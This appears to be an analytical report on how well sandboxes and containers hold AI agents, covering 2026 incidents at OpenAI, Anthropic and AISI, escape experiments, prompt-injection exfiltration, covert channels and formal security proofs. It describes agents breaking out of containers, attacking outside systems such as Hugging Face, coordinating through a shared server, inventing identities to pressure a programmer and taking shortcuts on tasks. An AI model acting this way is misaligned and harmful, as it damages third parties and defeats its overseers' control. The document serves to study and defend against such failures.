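| Newest QEMU and networking library, without unneeded features | Three zero-days and one flaw that newer kernels no longer had | Escape |
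| Firecracker in place of the ordinary virtual machine | Flaws that newer kernels no longer had | The host froze, but the agent did not escape |

Dinaburg counts three escapes from the ordinary virtual machine. The first is arguable because the host froze before the agent could read the file, though Dinaburg has no doubt the agent would have succeeded with some more work. The second is a problem for anyone who relies on patching, because one of the two flaws it used had no entry in the public list of vulnerabilities, so nothing marked its repair as urgent. The third took the agent about 12 hours. After several approaches failed, it combined flaws in QEMU, the kernel and the networking library.

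The test involved one tester and one machine. Dinaburg had switched off the kernel's protections against certain hardware flaws, but this does not explain the escapes, because the agent noticed, tried to exploit the flaws, and found the method too unreliable. A more serious limitation is that Dinaburg started the agent on the host and gave it a connection into the virtual machine, so it could have cheated. Dinaburg accepted that risk because the final exploit could be inspected. The arrangement also let the agent carry on after it froze the host and Dinaburg rebooted the computer. A crash might have ended the attempt if the agent had been running inside the virtual machine.

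Some ordinary precautions worked. The agent could not exploit a flaw in the host's printing software because a Linux access-control feature blocked the files it needed. It could not use another flaw because the virtual machine had no display. Dinaburg concludes that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has too much attack surface to contain a modern agent with hacking skills. That seems right for this setup, but a system with the newest kernel, hardware protections turned on and an alarm for crashes would have been harder to attack.

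Dinaburg calls Firecracker a substantially harder target, but says the agent might have escaped with more time. A good hypervisor also helps less if the operator runs an old version. In May 2026, Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that one of the five sandbox products they examined, which is built on Firecracker, had not changed its default version for 399 days. The developers of the underlying isolation software generally had fixes ready when they announced a flaw, but products took anywhere from zero to more than 471 days to adopt them.

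### OpenAI's package server

Nobody told the agents in OpenAI's incident to escape. OpenAI's technical report describes a research environment in which each agent worked in its own software container, while separate rules controlled the network. The package server ran JFrog's Artifactory, and some jobs could also read web pages through a controlled cache. This setup was meant to prevent uncontrolled outbound traffic and contact with forbidden destinations, and to let staff see what each model did on the network.

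The first attempt that OpenAI describes came on 8 May 2026, during training. OpenAI had unintentionally set an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on internet files that the agent could not reach. The agent tried to make the package server fetch the files and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note on the server asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and replied, using the server as a message board. They needed no software flaw to do this, because OpenAI had given all the agents the same login, which let them write files.

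On 26 May, agents got the package server to pass their requests to the internet. Around that time, an internal team noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access, but the activity continued through June. On 26 June, agents made themselves administrators of the server while taking ExploitGym, a test of skill at exploiting software flaws. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents probing the network. Staff traced the alarm to the test and saw that agents were using the server as a message board and a stepping stone. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop.

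The agents' heavy use brought the server down on 4 July, and the staff who investigated found that intruders had administrator access. OpenAI rebuilt the server, withdrew the shared login, blocked the routes it knew about and reported the flaw to JFrog. The managers responsible for incidents did not yet understand why the message board mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July. Shortly after midnight GMT on 8 July, agents were on the internet again through a different, previously unknown vulnerability in the same product.

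On 9 July, two agents independently got out of their sandboxes, and each took full control of the surrounding virtual machine. The second agent then tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked that attempt, but the agent got around the block by going through the package server, a connection it was allowed to use.

The agents were looking for answers to their test, and reasoned that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, might have them. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Impossible tasks were again part of the cause. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

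Hugging Face announced the intrusion into its systems on 16 July. OpenAI, which had not discovered the intrusion itself, made the connection on 20 July while investigating an alarm about its own systems. On 19 July, agents had used a published kernel flaw to escape one of the package server's software containers and take over the machine running it. From there they gained administrator access to a large part of the research infrastructure.

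OpenAI has since removed the package server from this environment. It requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one around the whole cluster of machines. It has also extended the automated monitoring of models' written reasoning, and says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI made that judgement with hindsight, and staff had already dismissed an alarm in June, so a new rule about responding to alarms may matter as much as the monitoring. The rule calls for staff to pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false.

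### The Claude Mythos Preview escape

Anthropic had reported a smaller failure in April, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document on the model's abilities and risks. In a test, a simulated user told an earlier version of the model to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The network rules were meant to let the computer reach only a few chosen services, but the model got around them, gained broad access to the internet and emailed the researcher. Without being asked, it also posted details of its method on several obscure public websites.

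The escape was limited. The restriction on network destinations failed, but the model did not reach its weights or any internal Anthropic service. The computer was separate from the system that ran the model and held its weights.

The same weakness showed up in training, where nobody had suggested an escape. In a sample of several hundred thousand training episodes, Anthropic found that the model tried to get around the network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%, always to download data that gave it a shortcut on its task. About one in five attempts succeeded.

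In a separate test by outside evaluators, Mythos Preview found no new way out of a sandbox that was properly configured and up to date. This is consistent with its results on SandboxEscapeBench, where every sandbox had a known weakness. The evaluators thought the model would probably have done better with a larger budget. GPT-5.6-Cyber found new flaws in August, but in a different kind of sandbox, so comparing the two results does not measure progress between the models.

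### The laboratories check their records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the test environments, had left the connection open.

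The network configuration failed here, not the isolation software, and neither company had checked it carefully enough to notice. In the most serious case, a model obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published a malicious package on a public site, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour. The two organisations Anthropic had reached had not noticed the intrusions.

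In a later assessment, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, in records that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as severe. It also revised its July explanation that the models attacked real systems because they believed these were part of a simulation. In later experiments, it gave one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, clearer evidence that the internet was real, but the model's behaviour changed little until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic still thinks that the isolation it had intended would have prevented all four incidents.

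AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a different problem, in which the container enforced its policy but the policy allowed too much. Agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of those actions. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to pressure a programmer into accepting malicious code, and the programmer refused. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. The virtual machines kept the agents away from AISI's other systems, but no agent tried to break out, so the incident is not evidence that the machines would have withstood an attempt.

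### Which layers held

In August Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on one layer of defence in these evaluations, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes an automated search of the company's recent internal evaluations. In those that used Anthropic's own sandbox tools, the search found no case of a model breaking out of the sandbox. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used, but the models had not compromised any outside system.

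Anthropic's experience with its products is similar. It reports that three standard parts have been dependable: the hypervisor, seccomp (a Linux feature that limits which kernel functions a program can use) and gVisor (a substitute kernel that sits between a program and the host's own). But a proxy that Anthropic wrote itself, to check where network traffic was going, let files leave through an approved destination. Three other flaws let Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, run code from a project before the user had agreed to trust that project.

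Anthropic's explanation is that well-funded attackers have been testing the standard parts for many years, while nobody had tested the new code in the same way. This is plausible, but it does not explain Dinaburg's results, since QEMU and KVM are also standard and have faced attackers for years. Part of the difference may be that few agents in Anthropic's products had a reason to attack the hypervisor, while Dinaburg's agent spent hours almost entirely on such an attack.

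OpenAI's package server was also a standard product from an established company. Like Anthropic's proxy, it accepted requests from the agent and acted on them using a connection that the agent did not have. In these two cases, that position seems to have mattered more than who wrote the component.

### Was it mostly misconfiguration?

One reading of this record is that the technology is basically sound and people used it carelessly. A competent operator checks that a network meant to be closed is closed, installs kernel updates, does not give every user the same login, and stops a test when an alarm goes off. If this reading is right, operators need better discipline, and it is premature to demand a new standard of security.

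The failures outside SandboxEscapeBench divide as follows.

| Failure | Main weakness | Could ordinary discipline have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary virtual machine, first attempt | Missing kernel update | Yes |
| Ordinary virtual machine, second attempt | Fixes missing from Debian 12 | Only by going beyond the normal updates |
| Ordinary virtual machine, third attempt | Mostly zero-days | Probably not |
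| OpenAI's package server | Shared login, ignored warnings and zero-days | In part |
| OpenAI's infrastructure, 19 July | Published kernel flaw and keys left by earlier agents | Largely |
| Mythos Preview's network restrictions | A way around the rules | Unclear |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Open internet connection | Yes |
| AISI's exercise | Policy that allowed internet access | Yes, with a stricter policy |

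Carelessness contributed to most of these failures but does not account for all of them, since OpenAI's agents used zero-days, as did Dinaburg's in the third attempt. Even so, OpenAI would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face if it had stopped the test on 27 June, when staff knew what the agents were doing.

On the other reading, capable agents find misconfigurations, and a standard that assumes there will be none is unrealistic. In iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, a container specialist concludes from the incident that "everything that can be exploited will be exploited." OpenAI now warns that groups of agents may find and abuse a single misconfiguration in an otherwise perfect environment.

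The strongest support for this view is that specialists make these mistakes too. Marchand and colleagues study container escapes and had chosen their container's faults themselves, but while they were building their benchmark, models found four ways out that they had not intended. Two of these relied on default login details in the virtual machine. Irregular's business is building test environments, yet at least one of them had an open connection in January that nobody discovered until July.

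*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers, one of which tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands that programmers had written for their own agents, collected from GitHub. Between 69% and 98.6% of the lists could be bypassed, depending on the kind of bypass. Such lists are weak because they permit any command the author forgot to include, and rules that permit only a short list of commands should do better. But Rashidi also notes that every enforcement method in the review depends on the policy being written correctly.

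The claim that agents "reliably" find misconfigurations needs qualifying, because most agents do their task and never test the boundary. Anthropic found only six intrusions in the 141,006 runs it first reviewed, though some of those runs may not have had an open connection. Mythos Preview tried to get around its network restrictions in about one training episode in 2,000. Agents that do test the boundary have often run into a task they cannot finish, so the risk is greatest for a laboratory that runs many thousands of difficult tests.

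Both readings are therefore partly right. Misconfiguration caused much of the trouble, and discipline can reduce it. But a wrong setting in ordinary software may do no harm for years because nobody looks for it, whereas an agent in a laboratory eventually will. The two views differ in practice over whether operators can check settings well enough without relying on people to remember. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the sandbox before every hacking evaluation, and to have the model attempt an escape under supervision first. It is not yet known whether such checks catch enough errors.

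A perfect hypervisor would not have prevented any of Anthropic's four incidents, because the models left through a connection that was already open. A security proof would have helped only if it covered the settings as well as the software.

### For which models and uses are containers inadequate?

The case against present containment measures is strongest for software containers that hold the most capable models of 2026, when those models have a reason to escape. These models can exploit known weaknesses for a few dollars, and the containers share the host's kernel, where researchers keep finding new weaknesses. The evidence is much weaker for smaller models. Claude Haiku 4.5 escaped in fewer than a fifth of its runs even though every container had a weakness, so a well-configured, up-to-date software container may be enough for such a model.

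An ordinary virtual machine is probably inadequate to contain a model that has strong hacking skills, many hours to work and no one watching. This judgment rests mainly on Dinaburg's experiment. At OpenAI, the agents of 9 July took control of the virtual machine around their sandbox, which is different from breaking out of that virtual machine. More testers could settle the question fairly cheaply by using current kernels and starting the agent inside the virtual machine.

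OpenAI's incident shows that isolating the agent's computer is not enough if the agent can also use a complicated service with its own internet access. This is true whether the agent runs in a virtual machine or a software container, and it also applies to commercial agents that depend on such services.

All the incidents at the three organisations happened during training, testing or internal use before release. In the hacking evaluations, the operators had removed the safeguards that come with released models. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions in its coding product could cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure to less than 1% of what it was under the usual test instructions. Ordinary customers are probably much safer than these incidents suggest, though part of that safety comes from alignment rather than containment.

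The evidence does not show that a minimal hypervisor with current patches and few connections to the outside is inadequate. Firecracker withstood one agent for a limited time, and a properly configured sandbox withstood Mythos Preview. Neither result shows that such a container would hold against a stronger model or a longer attempt.

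## What can get out through a boundary that works as designed?

Better engineering could in principle remove every flaw and wrong setting from a container. The container would still have to let some output through, because an AI system is useful only if something it produces reaches the outside world. For example, an agent that repairs software has to hand over the repair. The operators decide what output may leave, but they cannot foresee all the effects it might have.

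The security firm Lasso reported that attacks on a sandboxed agent from Nvidia could steal a user's credentials. According to *How prompt injection broke Nvidia's sandboxed OpenClaw agent*, Nvidia replied that the attacks fell outside its bug-bounty programme because the sandbox had behaved as configured. That may be a fair ruling about the sandbox, but a sandbox that behaves as configured can still let an attacker steal credentials.

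### An approved address and everything behind it

Claude Cowork, a desktop agent from Anthropic for general office work, runs its code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The virtual machine can access a folder the user has chosen and very little else. A proxy, a program that relays network traffic, lets it contact only the addresses on an approved list. The list has to include Anthropic's online service because the product does not work without it.

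Outsiders reported to Anthropic that files could leave by this route. In the case they described, a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, reading other files in the folder and uploading them to that account. The proxy checked where the traffic was going and let it pass because the address was approved.

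Anthropic had thought of the list of approved addresses as a filter on destinations. It now recommends treating each entry as granting a capability, because every function available at an approved address becomes part of the attack surface. This address offered file storage to all of Anthropic's customers, so anything allowed to contact it could also send files to any of them.

The company added a second proxy, which passes only requests that carry a token issued to that virtual machine. This proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer. It closes the reported route, but code that took full control of the virtual machine might be able to bypass it.

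Broad grants of this kind are common. Docker warns in its documentation that the default allowlist for its agent sandboxes includes broad patterns, such as one for Google's programming services that covers far more than AI. Willison (2026), a programmer who tests sandboxes and writes about them, describes a similar problem in ChatGPT. OpenAI allowed scripts from only a few websites, but one was YouTube, and researchers at Parameter Labs used a YouTube function as one step in taking over users' accounts. OpenAI has since fixed the vulnerability.

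Operators can narrow the grants. In one commercial sandbox that Willison describes, the agent holds a placeholder instead of the real key to an outside service, and a proxy substitutes the key as the request leaves for the approved address. The agent therefore cannot leak the key, but it can still do anything with the service that the key allows. Logs are a poor backup here because, as Anthropic points out, when hidden instructions have steered an agent into sending data out, the log records only a successful, authorised request.

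### Separate sandboxes, shared services

OpenAI's agents worked in separate sandboxes but left each other notes on the package server, and agents that read the notes acted differently as a result. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green sees in these notes the two things a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself, needs to spread among agents: a message that takes over an agent, and an agent that will carry the message to the next one. Green argues that if email, Slack and shared documents replace the package server, and people's personal agents replace the agents in training, the same two things are present outside the laboratory.

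Two sandboxes that share a writable service lack noninterference, the property that nothing one party does changes what another can observe, even if each sandbox is otherwise secure. The service may belong to someone other than the operator. Moody (2026) reports that OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for solving tasks together. The agents also created an account whose name looked identical to an administrator's.

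Anthropic found the problem by accident. Its staff had posted a working malicious prompt in Slack to discuss it when someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. They added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

How far such a worm would spread depends on how many agents each message reaches and how many of them follow its instructions. Suppose an agent that follows the instructions passes them to *k* others, each of which follows them with probability *p*. The worm grows if *kp* is greater than 1. Anthropic reports that single attempts at prompt injection succeeded against its model Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time on one benchmark. At that rate, each agent would have to pass the instructions to more than 1,000 others for the worm to grow, whereas three would be enough if the model followed them half the time. The benchmark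 did not test self-copying instructions, so these figures only illustrate how much the worm's spread depends on resistance to injection, which is a property of the model and not of any sandbox.

A reasonable objection to Green's comparison is that the agents on the package server were much alike and were working on the same tests, so they had more reason to heed each other's notes than an agent has to heed a stranger's email. Green acknowledges that nobody has yet seen a self-copying prompt injection in the wild, but cites evidence from OpenAI's alignment researchers that models will pass one on.

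The remedy in a laboratory is simple but expensive. Each agent gets its own copy of the packages and cannot write to anything that another agent reads. That would not work for personal agents, because their owners want them to exchange messages.

### Covert channels

Green notes that in September 2026, OpenAI paused training runs of its newest internal model after an agent used DNS to reach a chatbot on another machine. DNS translates website names into numerical addresses. Almost every networked program needs it, and operators tend to treat it as routine infrastructure. But each lookup request contains the name being looked up, and whoever runs the server that answers it can read that name.

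That is close to what Lampson meant by a covert channel. The sender needs something it can change and the receiver can observe. Some channels use storage, as when one program creates or deletes a file and another program that isn't allowed to read the file can still tell whether its name is taken. Other channels use timing. If two programs share a processor's cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data, one can fill it or leave it alone, and the other can tell which by timing its own work.

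A system can also send information through the timing of its official output. Suppose it may answer only yes or no but can choose when to answer, and an observer can distinguish 1,024 moments. The answer carries one bit, the amount of information in a choice between two equally likely options, and the timing can carry ten more.

Computers also draw power, give off heat and radio noise, and make their fans speed up. A nearby instrument can measure all of these physical effects, though shielding and distance weaken the signals.

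A covert channel needs a receiver that knows what to look for. That receiver could be another copy of the same model. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) considers a less obvious case, in which a model hides information in a processor's internal state and reads it back later, so the model is both sender and receiver.

Designers usually try to limit the capacity of covert channels, the number of bits per second they can carry, because eliminating them would require giving every program its own processor, memory and network. Much of that hardware would sit idle, and designers could still close only the channels they had thought of. Timing channels are especially hard to close, and the proofs about seL4, a formally verified kernel, mostly don't cover them.

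Adding noise lowers the limit on how much information can get out, but seldom to zero. Suppose a sender can signal 1,000 times a second, each signal is a 0 or a 1, and noise flips a fraction *e* of them at random. Information theory gives the capacity as 1 − *H*(*e*) bits per signal, where *H*(*e*) = −*e* log<sub>2</sub> *e* − (1 − *e*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *e*). If noise flips 40% of the signals, the capacity is about 0.029 bits per signal, or 29 bits a second. It falls to zero only when *e* is exactly 50%, because the received signals then carry no information about the ones sent.

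The US Defense Department's 1985 criteria for trusted computer systems, known as the Orange Book, took this approach. The Orange Book classed a covert channel of over 100 bits a second as fast and one of under 1 bit a second as acceptable in most settings. It also called for systems to be able to record the use of channels faster than one bit in ten seconds. Whether such limits are adequate for an AI depends on the size of what it might send. The table assumes a page of 3,000 characters at about one bit each, a common estimate for English, and a model with 405 billion 16-bit weights.

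| Capacity of the channel | A 256-bit secret key | A page of English | The model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits a second | 2.6 seconds | 30 seconds | about 2,000 years |
| 1 bit a second | 4 minutes | 50 minutes | about 205,000 years |
| 1 bit in 10 seconds | 43 minutes | 8 hours | about 2 million years |

A modest limit on how much data can leave the container is a strong defence against a model that tries to send out its own weights, but it does almost nothing to keep a password from getting out.

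### Guillotine, a hypervisor for dangerous models

An ordinary hypervisor runs on the same processor cores as the code it contains, so both leave traces in the same caches. Mickens and colleagues consider this unacceptable for a powerful AI, partly because a malicious model could use the traces to learn how its container works and plan an escape. In their design, the model and the hypervisor run on different cores with separate memory, and no wire connects the model's cores to the hypervisor's memory.

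The hypervisor's cores can stop the model's cores, read and change their contents, erase their hidden internal state and switch them off. They can also set the hardware so that the model cannot add new executable code, which is meant to keep it from rewriting itself. The model's cores have none of these powers over the hypervisor's cores.

To use a network, disk or graphics processor, the model writes a request in a small region of memory that it shares with the hypervisor. A hypervisor core examines the request and, if it looks reasonable, contacts the device and puts the result in the same region. The hypervisor also limits how often the model can interrupt it, and refuses connections from other Guillotine machines so that contained models cannot help each other improve.

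Isolation has six levels. At the lowest, the model may communicate under the normal rules. At the third, it loses all communication but keeps running so that people can study it. The higher levels cut the power and disconnect the cables, then damage the cables so that somebody has to replace them, and finally destroy the hardware by fire, flood or other means. A machine that loses contact with its control console disconnects itself.

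This would close many of the covert channels inside a computer. But the shared region of memory would remain, and the time a hypervisor core takes to reply could still leak information to the model. Guillotine is also a design rather than a working machine. It calls for a formal proof that the hypervisor is correct, and acknowledges that the whole arrangement would make a model more expensive to run.

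The larger gap concerns what the model may do through its permitted connections. A separate detector has to detect misbehavior by the model. Mickens and colleagues include this detector in the trusted computing base and sketch several ways it might work, but otherwise treat it as a black box. The incidents of 2026 mostly involved agents that acted through tools on other machines. A Guillotine hypervisor would treat those tools as another permitted connection, so it would let through any harmful command that the detector misclassified as harmless.

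### The person who reads the output

Somebody has to read a contained system's output and decide what to do about it. If safety depends on that person not being talked into something harmful, then the person is part of the trusted computing base, like the hypervisor. But nobody can write a specification of a human reader, let alone prove that the reader meets it.

Ordinary persuasion can be enough to get past people. In a controlled exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee a prompt with a friendly request to run it. The prompt looked routine but included a step for Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The employee ran it. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 repetitions. The model's own defences are designed to detect departures from what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the instructions. Anthropic concluded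 that only limits on files and network traffic would have stopped the theft.

A human carried out that attack, and the fear is that an advanced AI would be much more persuasive. The best-known evidence comes from Yudkowsky's role-playing games, the AI-box experiments, which began in 2002. Yudkowsky, playing the AI, talked by text with a volunteer gatekeeper for at least two hours, and the gatekeeper could win simply by continuing to refuse to let him out. Yudkowsky won the first two games, then won one and lost two of three later games played for larger sums.

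There were only five games, and the players agreed to keep the conversations secret, so nobody else can check what persuaded the losers. The gatekeepers were untrained volunteers with no dangerous machine to guard. They may have given in more easily than a real operator would, or less easily, since they knew exactly what their opponent wanted. The games show that a sensible person can be talked into opening the box, but they don't provide a useful estimate of how often it would happen.

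They may also test the wrong thing, because a real system does not need to ask for its freedom if people routinely act on its work. Other programs may also act on that work. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) found in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* that agents in four coding products seldom had to break the sandbox, because a trusted program outside it would later run or accept something they had written.

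Requiring several people to agree protects much better against one bribed or careless administrator than against a good argument from the model. Guillotine has seven administrators, of whom five must agree to loosen a model's isolation but only three to tighten it. If a model had a 10% chance of persuading each administrator independently, it would persuade five or more about once in 5,700 attempts. But the administrators would probably see the same output and hear the same arguments, so whatever convinced one might well convince the others.

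### Counting the answers

One response is to let the system only answer questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking Inside the Box*, call such a system an Oracle AI. They examine ways to control one, from physical isolation to rules about which questions are safe to ask, and conclude that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a related paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, warns that the owners might use the answers selfishly or destructively, and that an answer might be dangerous in itself.

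Yampolskiy has proposed restricting the answers further. People would ask only questions they could have answered themselves with more time and money, and the system would reply by choosing from options they had written. It could not then include an unfamiliar design or a persuasive essay in its reply.

A yes-or-no answer can convey one of two messages, and *n* answers can convey one of 2<sup>*n*</sup>. With ten answers there are 1,024 possible messages, and a team could list them all beforehand and decide what to do in each case. A page of English, at 3,000 bits, is one of about 2<sup>3,000</sup>, or 10<sup>903</sup>, possible messages, while the observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. No team can review every possible page in advance, so it has to judge the one it receives.

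The count has to include everything the reader can notice. If the system can also decline to answer, ten yes-or-no questions have 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, possible outcomes. The total also grows with use. A service that answered 1,000 yes-or-no questions a day would release 365,000 bits in a year, about as much as 120 pages of text. Operators who limit each conversation but not the yearly total may be letting out much more information than they think.

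A limit on the number of bits a system can output restricts how much it can choose, but not how much harm its choice can do. One bit is enough to cause serious harm if the question is whether a reactor is safe to restart. An oracle with aims of its own could also steer people through a long series of short answers, since each answer influences what they ask next. The limit works best when people would be content with any of the available options, because then even a hostile system can do little worse than choose badly.

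Short answers can be valuable. Identifying the most promising of 1,024 drug candidates takes only ten bits and might save years of laboratory work, provided that chemists designed the candidates and will test the one chosen. In mathematics, a system could write a proof of any length and pass it to a small checking program, and people would see only whether the proof passed. The checker would have to be secure against any input from the system, but it is far simpler than a human reader.

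### The price in usefulness

Most of the work people want from agents can't be conveyed in a few bits. Anthropic assesses its products by their "blast radius", the most damage a failure could do. In the chat service claude.ai, Claude runs code in a temporary software container on Anthropic's servers, with no access to the user's own files. The blast radius is minimal, but by Anthropic's account Claude can also do very little there. Claude Code can do more because it works with the files, commands and network of the user's own machine.

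Tighter containment sometimes makes an agent more useful. When Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox that blocked network access by default, the agent had to ask for permission 84% less often, because it could work freely inside the boundary. A boundary can also interfere with other protections. Companies that tried Cowork found that their security software could not monitor activity inside its virtual machine. Anthropic's remedy was to let administrators fetch event logs afterwards, which does not replace live monitoring.

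Companies are mostly under pressure to give AI systems more access. In April 2026, Anthropic considered the potential damage from Claude Mythos Preview too great for general release, but expected to release models of similar ability more widely as defences improved. It also wrote that its developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have refused outright a year earlier. Its reason is that as agents become able to do the work of a whole team, a company gives up more by not using them.

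While the company is only testing a software-repairing agent, it can keep the output small. Another machine scores the repairs, and the staff record a number from 0 to 100, which is less than seven bits, and delete everything else. To use the repairs, the company has to install the agent's code on systems outside the sandbox, where it will run with those systems' permissions. The company can have programmers read each repair, test it, and run the repaired program in a separate container. These measures reduce the risk, but the programmers become part of the trusted computing base, and a test can miss a fault that nobody thought to look for. If the company refuses to install anything the agent wrote, it avoids that risk but cannot use the repairs.

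## What would a proof that a container is secure have to say?

Suppose the company with the software-repairing agent announces that its container is secure. Nobody can prove or refute this until the company says what it means. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, distinguish three meanings. A secure system might withstand the attacks that people actually make on it over some period, or every possible attack, or every attack open to someone with specified powers. The company could establish the first only by waiting, and no proof could establish the second. A proof can establish something like the third, once somebody has fixed four things:

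- a model, which is a mathematical description of the system's possible states and of how each action changes them
- a security policy, such as the rule that only package requests and packages may cross the boundary
- a threat model, which might allow the agent to do anything that a program inside the virtual machine can do
- a list of assumptions, meaning everything that has to be true of the real machines and people for the model to describe them.

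The computer scientists Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer put the work in a similar order in 1982. *Noninterference*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides on their paper, lists three stages before the proof: finding out what security a community needs, expressing those needs as a formal requirement, and modeling the system. The fourth stage is the proof, which verifies that the system meets the requirement.

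### Every behaviour instead of a sample

Testing covers only the behaviours that somebody tried, which may be a tiny fraction of those possible. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue that Yudkowsky wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of a program that reads one kilobyte of input and so has about 10<sup>2,400</sup> possible inputs. If 10<sup>100</sup> of them make it misbehave, random tests at a billion a second would not hit one before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the program may be able to work one out.

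A proof covers every behaviour in the model, including those nobody thought of trying. It usually relies on an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that no action can destroy. Write *s*<sub>0</sub> for the starting state, step(*s*, *a*) for the state that follows when action *a* happens in state *s*, and *I*(*s*) for the claim that the property holds in state *s*. The property is an invariant if

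*I*(*s*<sub>0</sub>) is true, and for every state *s* and action *a*, *I*(*s*) implies *I*(step(*s*, *a*)).

The property then holds at the start, and if it holds after *n* steps it also holds after *n* + 1, so it holds however long the system runs. This proof by induction lets the prover consider each kind of action once, without listing the sequences in which actions might occur.

### Noninterference

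An invariant describes one state at a time, but a proof that no information gets from one party to another has to compare two different runs. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced noninterference for this purpose, which requires that nothing one party does can change what the other later observes.

Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, writes the definition as an equation. For two parties, an AI and the outside world, it comes to

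output(run(*s*<sub>0</sub>, *α*), *w*) = output(run(*s*<sub>0</sub>, purge(*α*)), *w*).

Here *α* is a sequence of actions by the AI and the world, and purge(*α*) is the same sequence with the AI's actions deleted. run(*s*<sub>0</sub>, *α*) is the state the system reaches after *α*, and output is the result the world sees when it then performs an action *w*, such as reading a file. The system has noninterference if, for every *α* and every *w*, the world sees the same result after *α* as after purge(*α*), so that it can never tell whether the AI did anything.

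If the AI can change a 0 to a 1 in a file that the world can read, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0, so the equation fails.

The equation covers sequences of any length, but Rushby shows by induction that checking single steps is enough. The prover first defines when two states look the same to the world, then proves three things: states that look the same give the world the same outputs, they still look the same after the same action happens in both, and no action by the AI changes how a state looks to the world.

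Language models choose their words partly at random, so two runs may differ even when their inputs are the same. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) therefore proves a probabilistic version of noninterference for programs that call language models. The proof does not cover what an observer might learn from whether a program finishes.

### Permitted releases

Strict noninterference from the AI to the world would make the AI useless, because the world would see what it would have seen if the AI had never run. The company would get no repairs or test scores, and could not learn that the agent had finished. Noninterference is a sensible policy between two agents taking the same test, but a policy between an agent and its users has to define what information may leave the container.

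Rushby's example is a device that encrypts network traffic. The body of each message must pass through an encryption unit, but the address goes through a bypass because the network has to read it. The private side must be able to influence the public side, but only by these two routes. The equation above cannot express this, because deleting the private side's actions changes what the public side sees. Rushby writes that Goguen and Meseguer's first attempt at a solution was incorrect, and credits J. Thomas Haigh and William Young with the first satisfactory one. Their definition deletes a private action only if no permitted intermediary later acts in a way that could pass on its effects.

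In a container, the intermediary is a gateway, and the AI may influence the network only through it. This rule restricts the route that information takes but not its content, so once the gateway has acted, the definition allows information about anything the AI did before then to reach the network. Rushby remarks in a footnote that what the encryption unit and the bypass must do is a separate problem. For a container, the corresponding problem of what the gateway must do is much of the difficulty.

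*Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs AI agents, draws on earlier research that classifies release policies by what information may leave, who may release it, where, and when. The company might allow only changed source files to leave, with two programmers' approval, through one review server, after the tests pass. Such a policy is specific enough to prove things about. But *Agent libOS* does not claim to control what a recipient does with information after delivery, and the company's policy would not either.

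### A toy container

A very small container is enough to show a complete proof. It has an AI, a gateway and an outside network. The state consists of three sets of messages: *W*, the messages waiting at the gateway; *A*, every message the gateway has approved; and *L*, the messages that have left for the network. All three start empty.

The policy is that no message leaves unless the gateway has approved it. In symbols, *L* ⊆ *A*, where *L* is the set of messages that have left and *A* is the set of messages the gateway has approved. Four kinds of action are possible.

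| Action | Effect | Why *L* ⊆ *A* still holds |
|---|---|---|
| The AI submits a message | *W* gains the message | *L* and *A* do not change |
| The gateway approves a waiting message | The message moves from *W* to *A* | *A* grows and *L* does not change |
| The gateway sends an approved message | *L* gains a message from *A* | The message was already in *A* |
| The network sends something to the AI | The AI receives it | *L* and *A* do not change |

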